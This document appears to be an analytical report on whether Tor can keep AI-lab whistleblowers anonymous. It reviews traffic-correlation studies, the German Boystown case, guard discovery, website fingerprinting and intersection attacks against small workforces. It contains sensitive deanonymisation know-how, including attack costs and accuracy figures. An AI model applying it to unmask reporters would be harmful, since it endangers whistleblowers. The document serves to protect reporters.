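3. In a small workforce, are the times of a report and its follow-ups enough to single someone out? If they are, an observer could do without detailed traffic records, and Tor's millions of other users would be little help.

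4. Can delay and cover traffic prevent a match at a cost that people will accept? Tor's designers decided against both for web browsing. The designers of Express and CoverDrop think they are affordable for short messages, but CoverDrop doesn't carry documents.

5. Can law, lawyers and other intermediaries make up for weak anonymity? Their advocates think they can protect people whom technology has failed to hide. CoverDrop's designers doubt that existing laws are strong enough, and even a good law may come too late for an employee who is afraid to speak in the first place.

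## Who is in a position to watch both ends

Most observers start with a view of either the reporter's traffic or the channel's, but not both.

| Observer | Reporter's side | Channel's side |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, reporter on a work device | Possibly everything on the screen | Not needed |
| Employer, reporter's own device on the office network | Use of Tor, with times and volumes | Only if it runs the channel |
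| Employer, reporter's own device at home | Nothing | Only if it runs the channel |
| Internet provider | Use of Tor, with times and volumes | Only if it also carries the server's traffic |
| Government | Whatever it can order providers to record | Whatever it can order hosts to record, or its own logs if it runs the channel |
| Operator of many relays | Only through the reporter's guard | Only through the exit relay or the onion service's guard |
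| Channel's staff or host | Nothing | Time and size of every report |

### The employer at work and at home

Tor protects very little on a work laptop. Many employers install management software that can log which programs run, which files someone copies and sometimes what is on the screen. An employer with such logs can see someone send the report without having to match traffic.

A private phone or laptop on the office Wi-Fi is safer, but the employer can still tell that it is using Tor. Most relay addresses are public, as Lee and colleagues point out, so the employer could search old firewall logs for devices that connected to Tor on a particular evening. But if the report went to a regulator, the exact arrival time is on the regulator's server, where the employer can't see it.

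An employer that runs both its own reporting line and the office network can watch both ends of the connection without outside help. The internal channels that SB 53 requires share this weakness. An outside vendor helps if it withholds exact submission times from the employer, but an automatic email alerting the compliance team to a new report would reveal the time to within a minute or so.

When the reporter is at home on a private device, the employer can no longer watch the reporter's side of the connection. It can't order an internet provider to hand over a customer's records, so it would have to persuade a court or the police, or find someone willing to sell the data.

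A market for internet traffic records may exist. In *Ist Tor eigentlich noch sicher?*, Matthias Marx describes how the security company Team Cymru offers internet providers free threat detection in exchange for their flow records, which are coarse summaries of who exchanged traffic with whom, when, and how much. Pooling records from many providers could give one company a view that no single provider has. Marx came across exposed Team Cymru databases in which he saw data from nine networks. He leaves open whether anyone has used the records to identify Tor users and does not report that employers can buy them.

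### Internet providers

A home internet provider always sees the reporter's side. Routing determines whether it, or another network further along, also sees the channel's side. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and traffic usually crosses several of them on its way to a guard and several more between the last relay and the server.

The best-known estimates of how often one network sits on both paths are more than ten years old. In *Users Get Routed*, Johnson, Wacek and colleagues (2013) simulated three months of Tor use for people in five European networks. For each location, they picked the outside network that saw both ends most often. In the worst location, that network could see both ends of at least one connection for 45.9% of ordinary web users within a day, and for over 98% within three months. In the best location, the three-month figure was 44%.

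Those percentages count a user as exposed if the network could match even one of a great many connections. The rate per connection is more useful for someone who sends a single report, and it was far lower. In the worst location, the median for ordinary web users was 1.6%.

People who kept returning to the same chat server did worse, with a median of 5.1%. Johnson and colleagues explain that visiting few destinations makes it more likely that a network near the user's guard is also near the destination. A reporter who logs in every month to read an update also keeps returning to one destination. If one network lies on the way to both their guard and the channel, its operator may see most of their visits.

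Johnson and colleagues left out networks that serve both the user and the destination, because such a network can obviously observe traffic at both ends. A regulator therefore has reason to avoid hosting its channel with a company that also sells home internet to AI developers' staff.

They also looked at internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. In the best location, fewer than 20% of users had a connection that a single exchange could match within three months. But an exchange's traffic passes through one place, so a single rogue employee could probably watch it more easily than traffic spread across a provider's whole network.

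Later work suggested that networks could see more than these figures implied. In *RAPTOR*, Sun, Edmundson and colleagues (2015) observed that packets often take one route to a server and another back. An observer needs to see only one direction of traffic at each end, so a network that carries the reporter's outgoing traffic and the server's replies could correlate the two. Routes also shift from day to day. Using a month of routing data from January 2015, the *RAPTOR* poster found that these changes significantly increased the number of networks able to see both ends.

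Tor has also changed since 2013, when each user had three guards and replaced them after 30 to 60 days. *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)* (Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues, 2014) proposed a single guard kept for nine months. If an observer controls a small share *g* of the network's guard capacity, a user with three guards has about a 3*g* chance of picking one of the observer's relays, compared with *g* for a user with one guard. Tor now uses one guard, though for less than nine months, so the 2013 percentages don't apply to Tor today.

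The recent figures from Lee and colleagues cover only the channel's side of the connection. The researchers simulated routing on the assumption that each of 77,787 networks hosted one onion service. They counted a provider as able to see a service if traffic between the service and a guard crossed the provider's network in at least one direction. On average, each of fourteen very large international providers could see 95% of the services. The 600 best-placed providers in the tier below averaged 89%.

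Lee and colleagues warn that they meant to test whether large-scale monitoring was feasible, not to estimate precisely how many services it would affect. In their tests, a router with a list price of about $40,000 tracked 100,000 addresses under heavy traffic without dropping a packet. A large provider could evidently afford to keep coarse records of an onion service's traffic, but to identify a reporter it would also need to see the reporter's connection.

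### Operators of many relays

Anyone can volunteer a relay, so an observer can also try to watch traffic from inside the network. Johnson and colleagues simulated an operator with 100 MiB/s of bandwidth, roughly 4% of Tor's total at the time. Within six months, more than 80% of users had at least one connection that passed through the operator's relays at both ends. An operator with a tenth of that bandwidth had less than a 10% chance of ever observing both ends of a given user's connection.

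The median wait to be chosen as the guard was 50 to 60 days, compared with less than two and a half days for the exit. Guards now change less often, so a new hostile operator has fewer chances to catch a particular reporter.

Some real operators have been larger than the simulated one. *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* quotes a news report on a group called KAX17, which had run relays since at least 2017. At one point, a Tor user had a 16% chance of entering through the group's relays and up to a 5% chance of leaving through them. If Tor chose the two independently, the group could see both ends of up to about 0.8% of connections to ordinary websites. A security researcher thought the group was trying to identify users, but its operator remains unknown. In 2020, SecurityWeek reported that after Tor removed most of another operator's relays, that operator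 grew from 4% of exit capacity to over 22% in less than a month.

An attacker can also take over relays that honest volunteers run. *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (Kaba, 2026) describes attackers who broke into servers in August 2026 and began intercepting traffic on 2 October through 333 exit relays, about a tenth of all exits. They wanted unencrypted email and the passwords of people logging in to remote servers. Kaba noticed when a login triggered a security warning, and the infected servers were offline within three days.

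The attackers passed encrypted web traffic along as usual, and nothing suggests that they tried to identify anyone, but they had controlled the servers for two months before anybody noticed. This kind of interception would not have affected visits to onion services, which use no exit relay. A relay operator would need to run both the reporter's guard and the service's guard to match the two ends of such a visit.

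### The channel's own staff and host

The channel's staff and the company that hosts its server can see roughly when reports arrive and how large they are. Neither sees the reporter's side of the connection, but someone else could obtain their records through a court order or a break-in and compare them with records from an office or an internet provider.

Instead of just waiting, a dishonest recipient could run some relays and find out which guard a visitor to its website was using. *From "Onion Not Found" to Guard Discovery* (Oldenburg, Acar and Diaz, 2022) showed that this usually took less than a minute and put the cost of the relays at about €1,600 a month, so the attack does not require a state's budget.

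The guard's address narrows the search for the visitor a great deal, though it doesn't reveal a name. In their 2014 proposal, Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues estimated that the median user would share a single guard with just over 2,000 others around the world. Few of them would live in the same city, and probably only one would work at a particular AI developer. An observer who could get connection logs from the guard's operator or its internet provider might be able to identify the visitor without any other evidence.

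Tor's main defence against guard discovery is Vanguards. Normally the software picks a new second relay for each circuit, and every pick is another chance for an observer's relay to end up next to the guard. Vanguards makes the software reuse a small set of relays in that position. Tor introduced a simpler form, Vanguards-lite, in version 0.4.7, and it protects people who visit onion services as well as those who run them. In tests by Oldenburg and colleagues, it stopped most attempts but left over 18% of users exposed to their method. They found that limiting how many circuits a browser tab could open worked better.

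### What German police did in the Boystown case

The best-documented case of a government combining these positions is the investigation of Boystown, a child sexual abuse platform that ran on Tor from 2019 until its shutdown in April 2021. According to heise online's *"Boystown" forum*, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had investigated for over a year without success when a foreign authority told it that the administrator, "Phantom", was using a Telefónica mobile connection.

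Mossbrucker and Bongen (2024), in *Investigations in the so-called darknet*, reported that German authorities had been monitoring individual Tor relays, sometimes for months, and using the data for timing analysis. The two journalists had seen documents showing four successes in the Boystown investigation. The BKA twice identified relays that the administrator's platforms used to connect to Tor, and twice identified the entry relay he used for Ricochet, a messenger that makes each user reachable as an onion service. The article describes four discoveries of relays, all in the pursuit of one man, although marx.wtf counts them as four deanonymisations.

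It is less certain how the police found the relays. heise online's *Boystown investigations* suggests that they exchanged Ricochet messages with him, so they knew exactly when each message left, and watched for matching traffic at several hundred relays that they had probably set up. The prosecutors would neither confirm nor deny that they had used timing analysis.

The police then had to find out who was connecting to the guard. On 17 December 2020 a Frankfurt court ordered Telefónica, which had almost 43 million mobile customers, to record for up to three months which customers connected to a server the BKA had named. That server was a Tor relay at the German hosting company Hetzner, according to *New surveillance method revealed* (2025). Telefónica identified the suspect within days and ended the monitoring. In 2022 a court sentenced him to ten and a half years in prison, followed by preventive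 detention.

The authorities say that Telefónica deleted everyone else's data without passing it on. Marx asks how the company could do that without already knowing whom it was looking for. heise online plausibly suggests that the BKA could ask who was connected to the guard while the suspect was online in Ricochet. That would probably have produced a short list. But appearing on it is weak evidence, and heise online notes that the police still needed ordinary detective work to convict the suspect.

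### The Tor Project's reply and the remaining disputes

The Tor Project's isabela and pavel replied that a guard discovery attack had identified one user of a long-retired version of Ricochet. His software had neither Vanguards-lite nor the earlier add-on that gave similar protection. They thought the last step of the attack had gone quickly because Ricochet showed when he was online and few people were using the same guard. Ricochet-Refresh, the maintained successor, has included Vanguards-lite since June 2022.

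The word "outdated" could be misleading here, because Ricochet-Refresh gained Vanguards-lite about eighteen months after the court order. Even someone who installed every update promptly could not have had it in 2020. The add-on might have helped, but users had to know about it.

It is also unclear whether Vanguards would have stopped the police. Vanguards makes it harder for an observer's own relay to end up next to the guard. A participant in the Tor Project's forum argued that an agency able to watch enough of the network from outside could find the guard without running any relays, and that Vanguards would not prevent this. The published accounts don't show which method the BKA used, and the Tor Project could not check because the journalists gave it only an outline of the documents.

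The two sides also disagree about how many kinds of service were affected. The Tor Project's statement covers only Ricochet, an old chat program, while Marx lists two successes against ordinary onion services running the current version of the protocol. If he is right, replacing Ricochet would not have solved the whole problem.

Nobody outside the authorities knows how often they have done this since. heise online's *Government, investigators and providers want to keep IP catching secret* reports that Deutsche Telekom had carried out no such monitoring in five years, that Vodafone declined to comment, and that the German government classified most of its answer to a parliamentary question. An association of German judges said existing law does not permit the practice.

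In November 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court suspended a related order for up to six months, as heise online reported in *Complaint*. A local court had ordered a provider to monitor its customers' lookups of one domain name. In *1 BvR 2317/25*, the Constitutional Court gave weight to the mass, secret and irreversible intrusion on customers under no suspicion. Such an order could identify people who open a reporting site in a normal browser, but it would miss those who use Tor Browser, which sends its lookups through Tor.

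### What carries over to someone who files one report

The Boystown administrator was an unusually easy target because he ran services that stayed online for long periods, and investigators could contact him on Ricochet at any time and see whether he was there. Someone reporting through Tor Browser accepts no incoming messages and shows no public sign of being online. Only the site they are visiting can send them anything, and only during the visit.

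The order to Telefónica also covered only connections made after the police knew which relay to watch. It would have captured nothing from a reporter who had sent one file before then and never returned. Someone who checks for replies every month from the same home connection is more exposed, since they will often have the same guard for two or three of those visits. If a provider has kept flow records, an investigator could also examine earlier connections.

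Other parts of the case apply directly to reporters. Telefónica could list the customers connected to a guard without breaking any encryption, and the list would have included anyone connected to that guard through Tor Browser. The police began with a tip that narrowed the search to one provider's customers, whereas an AI company would start with a much shorter list. Someone who took over a reporting channel could do what the police did on Ricochet, because they would see exactly when the channel exchanged data with the reporter.

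Police have allegedly also identified people who only visited onion services. Marx has collected US court filings about Operation Liberty Lane, an alleged joint operation by the United States, Britain, Germany and possibly others. In one case, prosecutors said that Britain had supplied a tip that certain IP addresses had accessed certain Tor sites, and that they did not know how Britain had obtained the addresses. The Tor Project calls the operation speculation. Marx takes the allegations seriously enough to question whether he should keep recommending onion services to journalists and whistleblowers. If the allegations are true, the difference in risk between the Boystown administrator and someone filing a report through an onion service is smaller than that case alone suggests.

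### When a company's view becomes a state's

Like the operator of an office network, an AI company can see much of what staff do at work but almost nothing of what they do at home on their own devices. When a report goes to its internal line, the company may also be able to see what the channel's staff see. Mossbrucker's assumption that only states can do timing analysis is reasonable for someone at home who writes to a regulator, but it does not hold for someone who uses the office Wi-Fi to reach the company's own line.

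A few developers can see more of the traffic. Google, for example, runs a large cloud business. If a regulator or charity hosted its channel there, the channel's side of the traffic would cross the network of a company whose own staff might use the channel. Most developers are not in this position. The costs in Oldenburg and colleagues' study suggest they could afford to rent relays, but they would still need connection logs from a guard or a provider. A company caught trying to unmask a whistleblower this way would also face serious legal trouble.

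The company could get further by persuading a government to investigate. It might report the leak as a theft of trade secrets, a federal crime in the United States, or the leaked documents might concern classified work. The police could then seek internet providers' records, which the company could never demand itself. In the Boystown case, the Frankfurt court accepted the effect on millions of innocent customers because the suspected crimes were so serious. A court applying the same test to one leaked safety report would have much weaker grounds for such an order. Intelligence agencies work under different rules. Meister's *German foreign spy agency BND attacks the anonymity network Tor* shows from secret documents that the BND had developed a system for monitoring Tor and given a prototype to the NSA.

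Some governments that might investigate a leak also run reporting channels. The regulator can see traffic arriving at its own server, and another agency of the same state may be able to order the reporter's internet provider to hand over records of the traffic at the other end. The regulator can make the two harder to match by not keeping exact arrival times and, where the law allows, by refusing to share its logs with leak investigators.

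## How accurately traffic can be matched on the Tor network

An observer who sees both ends of a connection still has to work out which traffic belongs together. Researchers have measured how accurately this can be done, mostly by sending their own traffic through the live Tor network, recording it at both ends and having a program match the recordings.

In these experiments, the true-positive rate is the share of genuine pairs that the program recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly matches. A program that accepts weaker resemblances will find more genuine pairs but also produce more false matches. A claim that a method is "96% accurate" therefore means little without the false-positive rate and the number of connections compared.

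### The 2014 test with flow records

Flow records are attractive to an observer because many network operators already keep them, but the records are coarse. In 2007 Steven Murdoch and Piotr Zieliński used simulations to argue that an observer could still match Tor traffic from only a small sample of its packets. The Tor Project later called this result "downright scary" because one packet in 2,000 on each side was enough.

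For *On the Effectiveness of Traffic Analysis Against Anonymity Networks Using Flow Records* (2014), Chakravarty, Barbera and colleagues tested traffic matching on the live Tor network. Test users in Texas, Belgium and Greece downloaded a large file through a Tor relay that the researchers ran. The researchers' own server sent the file and varied the download speed in a recognisable pattern. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the flow records of everyone using the relay, usually around 900 people.

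With detailed records, the program picked the right user in 76 of 90 trials and the wrong one in four. With sparser records from the university's router, it was right in 71 of 90 trials and wrong in six. In the remaining trials, it picked no one. After the researchers added a second relay, which brought the number of users to about 1,500, the program was right in 14 of 24 trials and wrong in three.

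The program was right in 81.6% of the first 180 trials. News reports turned a similar figure from the same project into a claim about 81% of all Tor users. Chakravarty objected in a comment on the Tor Project's blog that the figure described only the team's experiments. The mailing-list post *81% of Tor users can be de-anonymised by analysing router information* also included a note that its title was incorrect.

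The set-up also differed from most visits to a reporting channel. The test users spent five to seven minutes downloading from a server that the observer controlled, whereas a reporter usually sends a file or reads a short reply. An honest recipient does not manipulate the speed of the connection. Someone who had taken over the channel could, but the reporter would still have to stay connected long enough for the traffic to be matched.

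### Why the size of the crowd matters

The Tor Project's reply, written by Roger Dingledine, focused on the base rate, which is how rare true matches are among all the pairs compared. Dingledine took the paper's false-positive rate to be about 6%. He reasoned that if an observer had to find one connection among 100,000, 6,000 would look like a match, which could make the attack "effectively useless" on a large network.

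Dingledine's definition of a false positive differed from the paper's, as he admitted it might. In each trial, the program named at most one person, the one whose traffic was most similar. The 6% was the share of trials in which it named the wrong person, not the share of users who looked like a match. It gave six wrong answers in 90 trials with about 900 users each, or roughly one for every 13,500 comparisons. This isn't quite a false-positive rate either, because the program would have named only one person even if several had looked like a match.

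So the 6,000 was much too high, but Dingledine's general point was right. If the program judges each person separately, the number of false matches to expect is

expected false matches = false-positive rate × number of innocent candidates

A method that wrongly matches 0.1% of innocent people would produce about 1,000 false matches among a million Tor users. Among twenty colleagues, it would wrongly match someone in only about one investigation in fifty.

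| False-positive rate | 20 innocent colleagues | 400 innocent staff | 1 million innocent Tor users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 80 | 200,000 |

The reliability of a match changes just as much. Suppose the method also recognises the real sender 80% of the time, and the sender is among the people compared. About one match in 1,250 would be the sender in the crowd of a million, compared with about 98% of matches among the twenty colleagues.

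Tor's other users therefore protect a reporter only if the observer has to search among them. An employer who knows that the reporter is one of twenty people can rule out nearly all other Tor users before looking at any traffic. Going from a million candidates to twenty cuts the expected false matches by a factor of 50,000, more than most improvements in matching software could.

Even in a small group of suspects, an innocent person can be falsely matched. If the observer has no records of the connection the reporter used, every match is false. With 400 staff and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one innocent person matches. An employer who assumed that the reporter was in the records would probably accuse that person.

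### Machine learning and shorter connections

Before 2018, the best methods needed a lot of traffic. The method in *RAPTOR*, for example, worked well on a set of 50 connections, but only after recording 100 MB from each over five minutes. Congestion on Tor's relays disturbs packet timing, which made the general statistical measures researchers used unreliable on short connections.

In *DeepCorr*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) trained a neural network to recognise how Tor typically distorts traffic. They visited 50,000 popular websites over the live network, recorded both ends of each visit, and used half the recordings for training. They then compared each of the remaining 25,000 or so connections with all the others, which gave more than 600 million unrelated pairs.

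DeepCorr found close to 80% of the genuine pairs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using only the first 300 packets (about 300 KB) of each visit. Earlier methods found less than 5% on the same data. At the same false-positive rate, the share DeepCorr found rose from 62% with 100 packets to 95% with 450.

These results were a large advance, but they would not have let an observer identify everyone in the test. With 25,000 connections to choose from, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about 25 false matches for each connection. Only about 3% of the pairs the program matched would have been genuine.

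The paper's best-known figure, 96% accuracy, comes from a comparison with an older method, *RAPTOR*, using that method's set-up of 50 connections. The program chose the single best match for each connection after about 900 packets. This is much easier than searching 25,000 connections, but closer to what an employer with a short list would have to do.

Nasr and colleagues also found that the program did about equally well on websites and circuits it had not seen in training. However, its performance started to decline after about three weeks without fresh training data and was much worse after three months. An investigator with old records might therefore struggle to find suitable training data for them.

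Oh, Yang and colleagues doubted that such methods would work on a large scale. In *DeepCoFFEA*, they called the impact of even the best earlier attacks "questionable" because those attacks had to compare every pair of connections. Their system, published in 2022, cuts each connection into short stretches, compares these separately and combines the results. An unrelated connection may resemble the target for a few seconds by chance, but is less likely to do so in several stretches. According to their summary, *DeepCoFFEA* found 93% of genuine pairs, compared with 13% for the previous best attacks, and ran about a hundred times faster.

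In the same year, Rimmer and co-authors questioned how researchers had been collecting their data in *Trace Oddity* (2022). Earlier teams had recorded traffic leaving Tor by sending all of it through a single proxy server of their own. This made the delays between the two ends unrealistic, and neural networks readily pick up such accidental regularities. When Rimmer and co-authors used several proxies, the timings became more realistic and the attack they studied performed significantly worse. DeepCorr's designers had collected their data through their own proxy, so its reported success rates may be higher than it would achieve on a real network.

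### Shorter recordings and missing partners

Two 2025 studies tested conditions more relevant to a reporter. One used very short recordings, and the other used recordings in which many connections had no counterpart.

In *Early-MFC*, Yuan, Niu and Yuan (2025) recorded 39,426 pairs of their own traffic over live Tor, again using their own proxy. Their program used 200 packets per connection, about a fifth of what DeepCoFFEA needed, and compared each genuine pair with 9, 99 or 190 unrelated ones. It recognised 94% to 99% of genuine pairs. A second version recognised about 90% with only 20 packets.

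The candidate sets are about the size of a team or a small department, so false-positive rates matter a lot. Yuan and colleagues report rates of 0.01% to 0.16%, but these figures do not fit the rest of their results. Among 190 innocent co-workers, even the highest of these rates would produce a false match in only about one search in four.

In one test, the program correctly classified 98.95% of genuine pairs but only 98.42% of all pairs. The overall figure averages genuine and unrelated pairs, so the program must have scored below 98.42% on the unrelated ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore above 1.58%, not the 0.02% listed in the table. Four of the nine tests have the same problem. Most likely, some of the rates are written as fractions, so 0.02 means 2%.

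In one of the four tests, which had 190 unrelated candidates, the stated false-match rate of 0.04% would produce about one false match in every thirteen searches. The other results imply a rate above 3%, or about six false matches in every search. An observer would have a list of possible reporters rather than a single name.

Yuan and colleagues also retested the older programs on their own data. DeepCoFFEA found 84% to 96% of genuine pairs, and DeepCorr found 52% to 82%. Both generally did worse as the number of unrelated candidates grew.

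*RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) addressed a different weakness in earlier tests, most of which assumed that every connection entering Tor had a partner among those leaving it. A real observer sees only some of the traffic, so many recorded connections have no partner. Wu and colleagues reused DeepCoFFEA's public recordings, which they describe as automated visits to 100 popular websites over live Tor. They compared 500 connections entering Tor with 500 leaving it, and gave many of them no partner.

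RECTor found 85% of the genuine pairs at a false-positive rate of 20% when half of the connections had a match, and 70% at the same rate when only a tenth did. The older programs did worse in both cases. At a 20% false-positive rate, an observer comparing one report with the traffic of twenty colleagues who didn't send it would get about four false matches.

That rate may be too high for a large upload. Wu and colleagues made matching hard by using unrelated visits to the same websites, which produce very similar traffic. In the example of the 40 MB report, the eleven innocent Tor users had each sent only a few hundred kilobytes, so an observer could rule them out by volume alone. Someone who typed a few lines into a web form would be much closer to the test conditions, because several colleagues might have exchanged a similar amount of data at the time.

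At the other extreme, the programmer jpark60 advertises a true-positive rate of over 90% at a false-positive rate of at most one in a million for *ESPRESSO*, a public code release that builds on DeepCoFFEA. That would mean only about one false match among a million Tor users. If the method worked that well on real traffic, hiding among even a very large number of users would offer little protection. The results of *Trace Oddity* and RECTor are good reasons to expect worse performance outside the laboratory.

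### Matching visitors to onion services

DeepCorr, Early-MFC and RECTor all matched visits to ordinary websites, but some reporting channels are onion services. An onion service's guard combines the traffic of all current visitors into one connection to the server, which makes the visitors harder to tell apart.

SUMo, an attack from 2024, was designed for onion services. Lee and colleagues explain that it uses detailed packet records to separate the traffic of onion services from that of their visitors, and visits to onion services from ordinary browsing, before matching visitors with services. *MUFFLER* (Seo, You and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to disguise Tor traffic near its destination, puts SUMo's accuracy at over 99%. They say it works even though the guard combines the visitors' traffic, because the volume in each short period still exposes them.

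A method that is 99% accurate can still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1%, because nearly all the pairs in a large comparison are unrelated. On average, this would mean up to 100 false matches among 10,000 visitors, but no more than 0.2 among 20. A reporting site with little traffic also gives whoever runs the guard relay little data to combine.

### Flow records again in 2026

For more than a decade after the 2014 exchange, researchers paid little attention to flow records. In October 2026 Lee and colleagues returned to them, but to look for onion services rather than their visitors. Onion services are easier to find because anyone can connect to one and make it send traffic.

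The researchers ran their own onion service on the live network and kept only coarse records of its traffic, sampling one packet in 1,000 and recording a total for each minute. With approval from Tor's research safety board, they also ran a guard and recorded the same coarse totals for about 1,200 real users and services, with the addresses disguised. From these and a few recordings of their own, they assembled 12,041 candidates. The program identified the right candidate in all 97 trials of their main experiment and in all 29 trials with a service hosted on Amazon's cloud.

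A second method, which works on any onion service whatever it hosts, succeeded in 96 of 98 trials. A third method sent no traffic to its targets but worked only while someone else was flooding them with requests. When all the services were flooded at once and the observer had records for every one, it correctly identified 53 of 55. It did worse when some records were missing, finding 23 of 28 in the largest such test.

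The perfect score is uncertain partly because the 97 trials were overlapping hours from three runs, and the 12,041 candidates were hours cut from about 1,200 day-long recordings. The margin was also narrow. In the main experiment, the lowest similarity score for the right service was 0.72 and the highest for a wrong candidate was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. With many more candidates, a wrong one could easily score highest.

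Lee and colleagues answer the old base-rate objection by pointing out that an observer looking for an onion service has far fewer candidates to consider than one looking for a visitor. Tor has millions of users, but the researchers estimate that only about 30,000 onion services are busy enough to matter.

The result matters less for AI lab staff than it may seem, because a regulator's server is seldom secret. People know who runs it and often which company hosts it. Finding the server does not reveal who connected to it. A charity hiding its server from a hostile government would have more reason to worry, because an observer who found the server could then record its visitors.

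The study does show that coarse records can preserve a strong, repeated pattern, but a single report leaves much less to match. The 40 MB upload in the earlier example took 43 seconds, so records like these would show it as an increase in one or two of the one-minute totals. That would help little in a search through a million people, but it could be enough if only one of twelve colleagues had a similar increase in the same minute.

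| Experiment | Traffic | Candidates | Genuine matches found | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarty and colleagues, 2014 | Own users on live Tor, among a relay's real users | About 900 to 1,500 | 58% to 84% of trials | Wrong person in 4% to 13% of trials |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2018 | Own visits to websites over live Tor | About 25,000 | About 80% | 0.1% of unrelated pairs |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2025 | Own visits to websites over live Tor | 10 to 191 | 94% to 99% | Stated as 0.01% to 0.16%; above 1.5% in at least four of nine tests |
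| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Existing recordings of live Tor, many without a partner | 500 | 70% to 85% | 20% of unrelated pairs |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 (main experiment) | Own onion service on live Tor, among real users and services | 12,041 | 97 of 97 trials | None |

### Guessing the site from the reporter's side

All these methods need records from both ends of the connection, but website fingerprinting needs them only from the reporter's end, so an office network or a home internet provider could attempt it alone. Unlike traffic correlation, it works only for sites to which the observer has already recorded example visits.

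Onion sites are a natural target because there are far fewer of them than ordinary websites. *Circuit Fingerprinting Attacks* (Kwon et al., 2015) tested what an observer at the user's guard could learn. The observer could tell that someone was using an onion service 98% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and could then identify which of 50 onion sites the person was visiting 88% of the time, with a false-positive rate of at least 2.9%. Tor has since added padding to disguise the traffic patterns that reveal onion service use.

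Average results can mislead the operator of a particular site. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (Overdorf et al., 2017) tested three fingerprinting methods on 482 onion sites and found that some sites were much easier to recognise than others. The operator of a reporting page would have to test that page to find out how recognisable it is.

Laboratory tests tend to make fingerprinting look easier than it is. Researchers usually visit one page at a time with the same version of the browser, and test the program soon after training it. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez et al., 2014) found that accuracy fell sharply when people had several tabs open, when their browser version differed from the observer's, or when the training examples were out of date. In his reply about flow records, Dingledine cited fingerprinting research as another case in which a series of papers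 had misunderstood the base rate.

The base rate is an even bigger problem for fingerprinting because the observer has to judge every page loaded. Suppose the twelve employees who used Tor that evening each opened 50 pages, and one of those 600 pages belonged to a reporting channel. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the program would raise about 17 false alarms, so a page it flagged would probably not belong to the channel.

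In *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso carried out the first test of website fingerprinting on real Tor traffic. They trained their program on visits passing through an exit relay, with safeguards for the users. It was more than 95% accurate at recognising five popular websites, but less than 80% accurate with 25. They concluded that fingerprinting is probably impractical for more than a small set of sites.

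An employer might care about only a small set of sites, such as the EU's tool, a state attorney general's portal and a few newsrooms, which would match the easier part of Cherubin and colleagues' test. But few people visit these sites, so the employer would have to make its own example visits and would lose much of the realism of recording other people's visits. An exit relay would not help with onion services, since their traffic never reaches one.

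Shared software may also make reporting sites harder to tell apart. Many newsrooms use SecureDrop with nearly identical pages, and the EU's tool and OpenAI's hotline appear to run on the same commercial platform. A fingerprint might show that an employee had opened a page on that platform, but not whether the page belonged to a regulator or to the employer.

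## Whether submission times can single out someone in a small workforce

An observer who knows roughly when a report arrived, and has a list of people who could have sent it, may not need to match any traffic. They can instead check who on the list could have been using the channel at that time. One check usually leaves many candidates, but repeating it each time the reporter comes back may leave very few, because the reporter stays on the list while others drop off by chance.

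### How repeated use shrinks the group

Researchers call this an intersection attack. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) gives a general definition. On each occasion, the observer draws up the set *A* of people who could have been responsible, then keeps only those who appear in every set so far:

*I*ₜ = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₜ

The group left after *t* occasions, *I*ₜ, can only shrink or stay the same size. If the reporter is in every set and only one person is left, that person is the reporter.

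*Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon* (Feigenbaum and Ford, 2013) describes a dissident who uses Tor to write a pseudonymous blog about corruption in one city. The government controls none of the Tor relays involved, but it notes the time of each post and makes local internet providers hand over lists of the customers who were online at those times. Thousands of people may be online for any one post, but nearly all of them will be offline for at least one of the others.

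Wolinsky, Syta and Ford (2013) describe a similar scenario in *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks*, where the observer is a single network administrator doing a favour for a corrupt official. They did not know whether anyone had carried out this exact attack, but they compare it to the scandal involving CIA director David Petraeus and his biographer Paula Broadwell, which came to light through overlaps between hotel guest lists, IP addresses and email accounts.

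The method depends on knowing that several messages came from the same person. *Stealthy Traffic Analysis of Low-Latency Anonymous Communication Using Throughput Fingerprinting* (2011) likewise says that anyone who logs in often under one pseudonym becomes less anonymous over time. Anyone reading a blog can see that its posts are linked. A reporting channel also links a reporter's messages, through a case number or an inbox, but usually only the recipient can see that link.

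### An example with 200 possible reporters

Suppose 200 employees could have written a report. On any given occasion, 30% of the innocent ones happen to fit, meaning that nothing the observer knows rules them out. If fitting on one occasion has no bearing on fitting on another, the number of innocent people the observer should expect to have left is

(*N* − 1) × *p*ᵏ

where *N* is the number of possible reporters, *p* is the share of innocent people who fit each time, and *k* is the number of occasions. About 60 innocent people remain after one occasion, 18 after two and 5 after three.

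A reporter who connects once is therefore hidden among about 60 colleagues. After three connections, each person who fits all three has only about a one-in-six chance of being the reporter, so an employer that accused one of them would probably be wrong. After five connections, the expected number of innocent people who fit all five falls below one.

A larger workforce protects the reporter only slightly longer. *Riposte* (2015), the design for a messaging system with millions of users, notes that intersection attacks typically get harder as the anonymity set grows. But each occasion removes the same proportion of people, whatever the size of the group. If 30% remain each time, the expected number of innocent people left in a group of 200 falls below one after five occasions. In a group of two million, which is ten thousand times larger, this takes thirteen occasions, only eight more.

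The figures of 60, 18 and 5 also assume that the observer knows the exact times and that people's habits don't overlap. The table shows how the expected number of innocent people changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | After one occasion | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: 200 possible reporters, 30% fit each time | 60 | 18 | 5 |
| 50 innocent people fit 90% of the time, the rest 10% | 60 | 42 | 37 |
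| The same 60 innocent people fit every time | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Observer knows only the date, so 80% fit | 159 | 127 | 102 |
| Only 20 possible reporters | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
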